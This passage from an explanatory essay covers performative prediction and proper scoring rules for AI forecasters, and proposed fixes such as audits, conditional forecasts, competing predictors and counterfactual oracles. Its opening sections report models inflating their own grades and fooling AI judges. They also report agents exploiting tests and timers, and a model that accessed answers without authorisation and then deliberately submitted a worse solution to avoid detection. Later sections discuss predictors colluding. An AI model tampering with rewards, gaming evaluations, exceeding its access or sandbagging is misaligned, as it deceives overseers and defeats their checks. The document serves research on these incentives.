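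When the larger model's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward and the model did not grade itself, accuracy was about 0.20. Its grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The other model still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

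This is the simplest kind of tampering, because the model only had to write a high number, but it bears directly on rewards for stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used the formula R = c − (q − c)², where c is the grade and q is the model's stated confidence. A model that graded its own answers could set both to 1 and get the full reward of 1 for any answer. The formula rewards calibration only if something outside the model's control determines c.

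Models can also learn to fool a separate grader. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites cases in which AI judges accepted empty phrases as correct answers, and explains why such tricks help most on hard questions. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a trick that fools the judge gains most when every other answer fails and has no advantage when the others are right. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers used any of the 14 types of trick under study, so the researchers added examples to its training before reinforcement learning began.

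Difficulty had a similar effect on coding models. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested went looking for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. These models were trying to find the answer, not to alter the score. For a news forecaster, the equivalent would be finding an article published after the event. If hard tasks generally encourage shortcuts, questions with a large irreducible loss should encourage them most, because a forecaster can't honestly raise its expected score on those questions.

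Some models have interfered with how their performance is measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes reports from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which leading models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance. The survey warns that the reported rates depend on the tasks and software used, so they are weak evidence of how often models tamper in general. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that rewrites its own software may keep a change that corrupts its evaluation and build on it in later versions, whereas cheating on a single task may end with that task.

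Training a model to cheat on tests can also affect how it behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues compared an open-weight OpenAI model with a copy trained to cheat. Changing what the models believed about the grader's preferences shifted the original's behaviour towards those preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and the copy's by 86.

None of these experiments trained a forecaster of real events. A news forecaster has no delusion box during training if it learns from settled questions and a separate resolver determines the answers. It would have something like one if it wrote the summaries the resolver read or chose which articles the resolver saw. For an event with a 50% chance of happening, it could then improve its expected Brier score from 0.25 to nearly zero by confidently forecasting one answer and making sure the resolver recorded it.

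Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model that bears on whether a system would take full reward if it could. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It apparently gave up part of its score to avoid detection, as an agent protecting its future reward would. But it may only have expected a suspicious answer to lose marks on that task, in which case even a system maximising only its current reward would have done the same.

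## What happens when a prediction changes the thing predicted?

A forecaster that can't touch its sensors or its score can still influence an event if people act on its forecasts. Suppose a bank's computer model predicts that a loan applicant may well default, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate. The larger repayments then make her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* and call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts.

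A prediction's influence can also make it look wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that leads to drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less than predicted, largely because people acted on the forecast.

A performative prediction, which influences the event it predicts, can still be correct. If announcing a 40% chance of a bank run makes the true chance 40%, the forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it.

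### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Two papers from 1954 showed that a correct public forecast often exists anyway. Herbert Simon's paper was about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was more general and used a commodity market as its main example.

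In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises the argument with the equation p = R(P), where P is the public forecast, p is the outcome and R describes how people react. If R is continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump) and the outcome stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces.

For example, suppose a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if the forecast is 0%. For every ten points added to the forecast, enough drivers stay away to lower the chance by eight points. A forecast of 90% therefore lowers the chance to 18%, but a forecast of 50% lowers it to 50%, so that forecast is correct.

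For a single probability, the proof is short. A forecast of 0% can't be above the true chance, and a forecast of 100% can't be below it. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the true chance therefore starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the true chance never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point. For forecasts of several quantities, both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to more dimensions.

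If the outcome changes abruptly as the forecast changes, every possible forecast can be wrong. Suppose the switch on the lamp described earlier responds to a probability that the lamp will be on, instead of a prediction of "on" or "off". It turns the lamp on if the screen shows less than 50%, and off if the screen shows 50% or more. Every forecast below 50% is wrong because the lamp will certainly be on, and every other forecast is wrong because it will certainly be off. If the switch instead turned the lamp on with a probability of 100% minus the number on the screen, the reaction would be continuous and a forecast of 50% would be correct.

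### Random forecasts and unknown reactions

Randomizing the forecast partly solves the problem even for the switch that jumps at 50%. If the screen shows 49.9% or 50%, chosen at random each time, the lamp will be on about half the time. Someone who treats 49.9% and 50% as practically the same number will then find the forecasts well calibrated.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that learning algorithms can find random forecasts of this kind efficiently, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. Such an algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how people will react, because it learns by announcing forecasts and observing what happens. Its average error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many observations.

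Such forecasts can be useless, though. Anyone could tell exactly what the lamp would do from whether the forecast was 49.9% or 50%, but the forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every calibration test, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst possible score. Suppose the chance of an event always becomes whatever the forecaster says it is. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 100% would both be perfectly calibrated, but the first would score 0.25 and the second a perfect 0.

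The 1954 proofs had a different weakness. They show that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If drivers react only half as strongly as the traffic forecaster assumes, announcing 50% will leave a 70% chance of a jam, and the correct forecast is about 64%.

How much this matters depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (like drivers avoiding a jam), from "trackers", who do the same (like depositors in a bank run). In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everybody is a tracker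 and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a stricter limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. So the 1954 result disproves the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee one in any particular market.

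### When the wrong forecast scores best

Even if a correct forecast exists and the forecaster knows it, a proper scoring rule may reward a different one. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose a forecast of p makes the true probability of a run

q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

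If the newspaper announces a 0% chance of a bank run, the actual chance is still 20%. If it announces 100%, enough readers withdraw their money to raise the actual chance to 70%. When the newspaper announces a probability p, the actual chance is 0.2 + 0.5p, so the two are equal only at p = 0.4.

The expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as before, but now both terms depend on the forecast:

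| Forecast | True probability | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Penalty for error, (p − q)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecast of 0% scores better than the forecast of 40%, even though it is wrong by 20 points and the 40% forecast is exactly right. Putting the formula for q into the score gives 0.2 + 0.1p, so lowering the forecast always improves the score.

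A small departure from the truth improves the forecaster's score because the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error. If the forecaster says 38% instead of 40%, the true probability falls to 39%. The one-point error adds 0.0001 to the penalty, but the event becomes easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.0021.

Log loss changes the size of the distortion but doesn't remove it. A forecast of 0% would now bring an infinite loss if a run occurred. The best forecast is about 18%, which makes the true chance about 29% and gives an expected loss of 0.638 nats, compared with 0.673 for the honest 40%.

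Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. They also prove that if the reaction to the forecast is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point.

If there are several fixed points, a proper score also favours extreme ones. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example, the reaction curve has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts are honest, but their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecaster therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail. The best score comes from predicting a run with complete certainty, which by their formula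 makes the true probability about 95% and the expected score 0.054.

The strength of the forecaster's influence limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true probability. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the error can't exceed the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the worked example, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by half a point, so the best-scoring forecast of 0% can be wrong by at most 25 points, and its actual error is 20 points.

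Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical size of the errors by generating random linear functions for how the true probabilities of five possible outcomes react to a forecast. Across 948 of these functions, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of them. Because the functions were random, these figures don't measure how large the errors would be in forecasts of real events.

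If a forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, we can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event as close to the truth as we like. No proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes, and when the influence is weak, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to it. Even the rules that work for two outcomes are impractical, as the next section explains.

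### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In the worked example, whether a predictor ends up at 0% or 40% depends on how its training treats the effect of its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution. A predictor is performatively stable if it scores at least as well as any other predictor would on the data its own forecasts produced. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would score better when each is scored on the data its own forecasts produce.

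The 40% forecast is stable because the chance of a run is 40% once the newspaper announces it. The 0% forecast is optimal under the Brier score, but it isn't stable. Once the newspaper announces it, the chance of a run is 20%, and a statistician looking at the results would recommend changing the forecast to 20%.

If the newspaper follows this advice, the chance rises to 30%, and the next set of results will suggest a forecast of 30%. Further rounds give 35%, 37.5% and so on, halving the distance to 40% each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining always converges to a single stable point if the loss function curves enough, its slope changes smoothly, and the reaction to the prediction is weak enough. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, the reaction is weak enough if a one-point change in the forecast always changes the true probability by less than one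 point.

Retraining can fail if the reaction is stronger. Suppose a forecast that a traffic jam has probability P makes its actual probability 100% minus P. A forecast of 50% would be correct, but a newspaper that started at 90% would switch to 10%, then back to 90%, and keep alternating indefinitely. With the switch that jumps at 50%, retraining alternates between 0% and 100%, and no forecast is correct. Even then, there is an optimal forecast of exactly 50%, which keeps the lamp off and scores 0.25, while anything below 50% turns the lamp on and scores worse.

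Another of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one simple case, the probability of heads is 60% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 63%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 70%, although the true chance is then only 65%. A forecaster seeking the best score would therefore appear overconfident, much like one that training had pushed too far towards certainty for other reasons.

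Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal solutions are close together if the influence is weak and the loss function is well behaved. A stable solution is then nearly as good as the optimal one for a developer who wants only a low loss. The stable forecast is better than the optimal one for a reader who wants to know the truth, because it is correct.

Oesterheld and colleagues find that several other methods also lead to fixed points or close to them, including gradual training that treats each outcome as given, certain methods of learning from regret, and prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. None of these methods rewards a forecast for its effect on the event, so none favors fixed points with higher scores. Which fixed point they reach or approach depends on circumstances such as where training starts. In the version of the bank example with three fixed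 points, retraining ends at 10% if it starts at 50%, and at 90% if it starts at 70%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the bank probably survives in one case and probably fails in the other.

### Would ordinary training find the better-scoring forecast?

In 2019, a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*, prompted a debate about this question. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises the story as being about a forecasting system that its makers set up to be as accurate as possible, but that interferes with the world in ways they didn't intend. Two worries in the story are that stocks will rise or fall because the system predicts they will, and that the system will nudge people into being more predictable.

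John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a system would not, by default, look for predictions that come true because it announces them. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but it would treat that machine like any other object. He compared the system to a trainee neuroscientist, who has a brain but must learn how brains work from observation. The system also can't know what it will predict until it has finished working it out.

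Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. A system that had to predict its own behaviour would contain the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its model of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and the system would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell objected that most training data isn't about the system at all, so there might be nothing to duplicate.

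Lukas Finnveden objected that if training ever produced a model that found self-fulfilling predictions, its predictions would come true and training would favour it, even if the model had no self-knowledge. But he limited this to training in which the system's predictions affect the data later used to score them. He agreed that a system would probably not behave this way if it trained only on data it couldn't affect and its parameters were then frozen.

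Demski added that a predictor might arrive at self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. Suppose someone often asks the system what they will do next and tends to follow its answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and its next predictions reinforce it. After many rounds, the person becomes much more predictable.

In the worked example, part of this disagreement depends on the training method. Supervised training compares the forecast with the outcome and ignores the forecast's effect on that outcome. With the Brier score, the average slope used in the update is 2(p − q), which is zero at a forecast of 40%. Training therefore settles at this honest forecast, even though a forecast of 0% would score better.

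Now suppose the developers use reinforcement learning on live forecasts. In some weeks the newspaper announces 30% and in others 50%, and the reward for each forecast is minus its Brier score on that week's outcome. The average reward is −0.23 for 30% and −0.25 for 50%, so training favours the lower forecast. It will keep favouring lower forecasts until the forecast reaches 0%. This happens even if the system has no model of itself or its readers, because the rewards already include the effect of each announcement.

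If the developers instead announced 40% and scored forecasts of 30% and 50% against the same outcomes, both would average −0.25, and training would favour neither. Training on settled questions works the same way, because all of a forecaster's trial answers to a question are scored against the same outcome. Finnveden's distinction therefore seems right to me. Maxwell's argument makes it less likely that a system would find these strategies by reasoning about itself, but it could still find them by trial and error during live reinforcement learning.

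### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether small learning systems would change their own data to improve their scores. They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, so that the learner acts as if it didn't exist.

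In one test of supervised learning, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. The system can therefore accept a worse score now to get a better one later.

Their test of reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agents to maximize only the current step's reward, so they should defect every time. An agent that cooperates is responding to an incentive its designers meant to hide.

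Standard training methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, systems with large populations often failed. Each learner was still training only for the current step, but the copying favoured learners that were already benefiting from their earlier behaviour.

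One agent, which used Q-learning to estimate the value of each action from past rewards, failed without any such copying. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected, which could make cooperation look at least as good. If its previous moves had been evenly mixed, defecting would have looked better, with an average reward of 0 against −0.5 for cooperating.

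Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. By design, seeing an article makes users more interested in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

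The simulated users would have changed even without population-based training, because the researchers built the systems' influence on them into the simulation. The training method added selection for systems that benefited from this influence. The systems were tiny, and no experiment of this kind has shown a large language model shifting its own data to make forecasting easier.

The result still matters when companies choose between forecasters. Suppose newspapers in different cities use forecasters that all train honestly, but one happens to announce 0% for every bank. If people react as in the worked example, that forecaster's score averages 0.20 while the others average 0.24. A company that copies the best-scoring forecaster to every city will then select the one that makes runs less likely and misstates their probability. In another setting, the same procedure could select a forecaster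 that makes something harmful more likely.

### Influence without any aim

Many predictions influence their own outcomes even though the system that makes them does not aim to. King and Mertens argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023) that such predictions are hard to correct because they "prompt no error signals". A prediction that comes true looks like a success even if it helped cause the outcome.

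Suppose a borrower has a 10% risk of default at the normal interest rate and a 20% risk at a higher one. A model predicts 20%, the bank charges the higher rate, and 20% of borrowers like her default. The model is perfectly calibrated, and retraining it on the results will leave it unchanged. A prediction of 10%, followed by the normal rate, would have been equally well calibrated, but the bank never sees what would have happened at that rate.

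King and Mertens quote a law review article on credit scoring by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who warn that scores can create the financial distress they are supposed only to indicate. The same article applies the point to hiring, where marking someone as a bad prospect can make them harder to employ. If employers reject everyone with a low score, the low scorers' lack of work experience will seem to confirm the scores, and no employer will find out how well they would have done the job.

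Medical prognosis can follow the same pattern. If doctors withdraw intensive care from patients whom a model expects to die, those patients will usually die, including any whom treatment would have saved. A mistaken prediction of recovery is easier to detect. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the model and treated these patients less aggressively, more would have become seriously ill, and the results would have contradicted the prediction.

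In the best-known experiment, at a school in the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave pupils an intelligence test and told teachers that it identified children who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, they had chosen these children, about 20% of the pupils, at random. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

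A prediction can also come true by changing how people measure the outcome. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may help her learn more by setting her harder work, or may just mark her essays more generously. If a model predicts high crime in a neighbourhood and the police send extra patrols, officers will probably record more crime there even if people commit no more of it.

The school experiment assigned predictions at random, so it is much better evidence than most of the other examples, which rest mainly on a plausible mechanism. Measuring the effect in lending or medicine would mean acting on random predictions for some people or withholding the real ones. King and Mertens note that such studies are hard to run without misleading the people involved. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that developers and regulators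 have responsibilities for this kind of influence, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have largely neglected those responsibilities.

These systems can all affect what they predict without being optimized to do so. The credit model fits past loans and would produce the same number if nobody read it. A credit model optimized to improve its score by influencing borrowers would favour whichever rate made the outcome easier to predict, which would not always be worse for the borrower. It would predict 10% for the borrower above, because that would lower its expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, and she would get the normal rate. But if another borrower had a 60% risk at the normal rate and an 80% risk at the higher one, it would predict 80%, because its expected score would be 0.16 instead of 0.24.

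Checking calibration can't distinguish the two kinds of model here, since every one of these predictions is correct once the bank has acted on it. A better test is to change how strongly people react while keeping the honest forecast the same. In the bank-run example, the honest forecast is 40% if the true chance is 0.2 + 0.5p, and it is also 40% if the chance is always 0.4, whatever the newspaper says. A forecaster that has influence but doesn't use it to improve its score should say 40% in both cases. One that uses its influence to get a better Brier score will say 40% when its readers ignore it and 0% when they don't. Researchers can run this test in a simulation, where they control the readers, but it would be much harder with real depositors.

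## Can the incentive to influence be removed without losing accuracy?

Developers would do better to avoid training a forecaster that exploits its influence than to catch one in a simulation. Proper scoring rules encourage this exploitation because a forecaster can improve its expected score by making events easier to predict. Researchers have tried to remove the incentive by changing the score, making predictors compete, scoring only forecasts that nobody read, and keeping the effects of forecasts out of training. All these methods can work, but some need a lot of extra data and one needs an auditor who already knows the right answer.

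### Audits and fixed pay

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the score. In the bank-run example, the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.5x if the newspaper announces x, so the honest forecast is 40%, but a forecast of 0% gets the best expected Brier score. If an auditor adds a penalty of k times the squared distance between the forecast and 40%, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1x + k(x − 0.4)², which is lowest at x = 0.4 − 0.05/k, provided k is at least 0.125. The best forecast is therefore 35% if k is 1 and 39.5% if k is 10, and it stays below 40% however large k is.

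Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Paying the forecaster the same amount whatever happens solves it, because the fine is then the only part of its reward that it can affect. The best forecast is then 40% for any value of k.

The auditor has to know the true probability, but an auditor who knew it would not need a forecaster, as Chan acknowledges. An audit of human experts can sometimes rely on other evidence, such as subpoenaed documents that show what a bank's economists really believed. It is unclear how to audit an algorithm this way.

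It is also unclear which probability the auditor should use. In one of Chan's models, extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they expect her to win easily. If she has a 90% chance of winning before anyone publishes a forecast, publishing a forecast of 90% lowers her chance to 64%. The audit would still reward the forecaster for saying 90%.

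### A forecast for each possible response

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care. Its expected Brier score is 0.13 (lower is better), while any forecast that got them the care would score at least 0.41.

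The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. The answers "20% with extra care" and "90% without" are correct whatever the hospital decides. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of future emissions.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this works. Developers who know only which things can influence which can be sure that a correct forecast exists only if the listed conditions cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. The hospital's two forecasts might not be enough, for example, if a frightening one also led relatives to move patients elsewhere.

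Conditional forecasts can also make retraining much faster. Each time the newspaper retrained on its own results, its forecast moved only half the remaining distance to 40%. Boeken and colleagues show that one round of retraining is enough if the conditions cover every route from forecast to outcome and each possible response sometimes follows each forecast. For the hospital, the second requirement means sometimes withholding care that would probably save a life.

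Even if a correct pair of forecasts exists, a proper score may not reward it. If the predictor is honest, the hospital gives the extra care and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). If it claims the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care and never tests that false forecast. The predictor then has an expected score of 0.09 for its accurate forecast of a 90% risk without the care. In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if a single predictor advises someone who always takes the most promising action.

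Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result, in which even the forecast that gets tested can be wrong. Suppose an investor chooses between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 10% chance, and picks B only if the forecast for B is exactly 15%. An honest predictor is tested on A and has an expected squared error of 0.25, while one that says 15% is tested on B and has a lower expected error of 0.0925. Few people behave like this investor, but a developer who knows nothing about how people will react cannot rule it out, so no ordinary scoring rule is safe in every case.

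### Paying for results or only for errors

Scoring rules can still work if the developer knows more. Boeken and colleagues build on an earlier proposal to reward the predictor according to how well things turn out for the person it advises. If the hospital's predictor gets a reward of 1 when a patient survives and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.8 when the hospital gives the extra care and 0.1 when it doesn't. Lying about the extra care therefore no longer increases its reward.

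However, the predictor would also earn 0.8 by forecasting "50% with extra care, 60% without", because the hospital would make the same decision. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a proper score, small enough never to outweigh the benefit of the better decision. If the hospital knows that the two survival rates differ by more than 0.1, it can add 0.1 × (1 − Brier score). The honest forecasts then earn 0.884 on average, the 50% and 60% forecasts 0.875, and the harmful lie 0.191.

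This requires the hospital to express what it wants as a number, which is easy for survival but hard for most of what people value. It also gives the predictor a stake in the outcome. A predictor rewarded for patients' survival would gain by altering the hospital's records of who survived, even if it had no incentive to make patients predictable.

The other method charges the predictor only for its error, which is the term (x − q)² in the expected Brier score, where q is the true probability once people have reacted. If the same forecast applies to n similar cases, and the event happens in a fraction f of them, then

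(f − x)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

equals this term on average. The subtraction allows for luck. Suppose the newspaper announces 40% for each of 100 similar banks and 45 have runs. The squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is also 0.0025, so the estimated error is zero. If it announces 0% and 20 banks have runs, the estimated error is 0.038, so the honest forecast now does better.

The estimate needs at least two cases, and is very noisy with only two, but a presidential election provides only one. The method also doesn't rule out manipulation when the forecasts are conditional. The hospital's predictor has an expected error of zero if it is honest, but also if it gives a false forecast for the extra care and is right about the decision the hospital then makes. The method therefore gives the predictor no incentive to steer the hospital away from the extra care, but also no incentive to avoid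 doing so unless the hospital sometimes tests both options.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and reward each for beating the others. With two predictors, X and Y, each receives the other's Brier score minus its own, so their rewards always add up to zero. The hospital asks each predictor for both forecasts and, for each option, believes the more optimistic forecast. The table shows the expected rewards if both predictors correctly predict a 90% risk without extra care.

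| X's forecast with extra care | Y's forecast with extra care | Hospital's decision | X's reward | Y's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

Neither predictor can increase its reward by influencing the hospital any longer, because both face the same uncertainty. If the hospital gives the extra care, both have an unavoidable Brier score of 0.16, and if it doesn't, both have 0.09. Subtracting one predictor's score from the other's cancels these amounts, as it did when developers scored a forecaster against a market price.

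In the last row, the hospital makes the wrong decision, but the situation is unstable. If either X or Y switched to the honest 20%, the hospital would give the extra care and the one that switched would gain 0.56. Exaggerating the benefits of the worse option fails too. If X reports only a 5% risk without extra care, the hospital withholds that care, 90% of the patients die, and X loses 0.72 to an honest Y.

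Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, the person they advise chooses the best action and gets honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes can still be wrong, though a rival may be able to gain from large errors. To get honest forecasts for those actions as well, the hospital can choose at random among the options it finds acceptable. An older method required it to take every action occasionally, including terrible ones. If it took a terrible action once in 10,000 decisions, it would need about a million decisions to collect 100 examples of that action.

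A long list of options is less of a problem, because the decision-maker can repeatedly divide it in half and ask which half contains the best one. A thousand options take about ten comparisons. If the list is too coarse, the forecast can still have some influence on choices the list doesn't cover. For example, someone who asks only which restaurant to choose might still let the forecast affect what they order.

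Competition can help even with a single public forecast. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of X's forecast, x, and Y's competing forecast, z, and readers react to it as before. X's expected reward is then ½[(z − 0.4)² − (x − 0.4)²], so its best forecast is 40%, whatever Y forecasts. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover this case. The result depends on readers reacting in proportion to the published forecast, and less than one for one.

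Hudson also tested competition in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. To make manipulation easy to learn, he adjusted each model during training according to how its forecasts changed the decision as well as how accurate they were. Without competition, the models learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. They scored best on the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The benefit to the person they advised also stopped growing early. With competition, accuracy and benefit both kept improving.

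In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed more of the manipulation, and faster, than training in which forecasts could no longer affect the decision. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate version gains if the decision-maker tests the point on which the two versions disagree. These results suggest that removing the incentive need not reduce accuracy, but they come only from a toy world.

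### Could the predictors collude?

Two predictors whose rewards add up to zero cannot both gain points by colluding, but in the last row of the table they can collude without losing any. If both also wanted the hospital to save money, they could both call the extra care useless and lose no points, as long as neither broke the agreement.

Each predictor would gain 0.56 points per patient by switching to the honest forecast if its rival did not switch. Hudson's training method strengthens this incentive because it treats the rival's forecast as fixed when updating a model. The incentive might disappear if the predictors were copies of one model and each expected the other to do whatever it did. Switching would then earn zero, because the other copy would switch too.

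With more than two predictors, coordination can even help the decision-maker. An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), considers a decision-maker who averages all the forecasts. One honest predictor among many may be unable to change the decision, but if one predictor's lie prevents the best choice, all the others can act together to expose the lie and take points from the liar. The proof assumes that the predictors want only points. The simulated models had no other aims, so the experiments are not evidence about predictors that have them.

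### Scoring only unread forecasts

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system whose reward depends on its answer only when nobody reads it. Suppose that on 1% of days, chosen at random, the newspaper withholds the forecast until everyone knows whether there has been a run on the bank. The system receives its Brier reward for those days and a fixed reward for all the others. Nobody reads the withheld forecasts in time for them to affect the bank, so an ordinary proper score rewards honesty again. The system must not know in advance which days these are, or it would have no reason to forecast well on the rest.

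An honest system then reports the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. Suppose that chance is 30%. On an ordinary day, the newspaper prints the 30% forecast, which raises the chance to 35%, so the published forecast is five points too low. People sometimes want a forecast that assumes no publication. A health ministry, for example, may want to know how far a disease would spread if nobody received a warning. Such a forecast is less useful to a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive tomorrow.

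The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Turtel and colleagues trained their news forecaster on 7,076 questions. If 1% of forecasts went unread, collecting that many unread forecasts would take about 700,000 live questions. A higher rate would speed this up but leave people without forecasts more often, and some of the unread forecasts would be warnings of disasters.

The protection also fails if the system pursues later rewards. It could then use the forecasts that people read to make banks more predictable by the next day its forecast is scored. Armstrong's design therefore needs a system that pursues only the reward for its current answer.

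### Training on a fixed record

Questions that were settled before training provide similar protection without wasting any forecasts. Bengio's team builds on this in Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero. Developers train its central predictor with the consequence-invariant method, fixing the dataset before training and comparing versions of the predictor only on that dataset. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with chatbots, which learn to "care" about the consequences of their outputs because developers train them to please.

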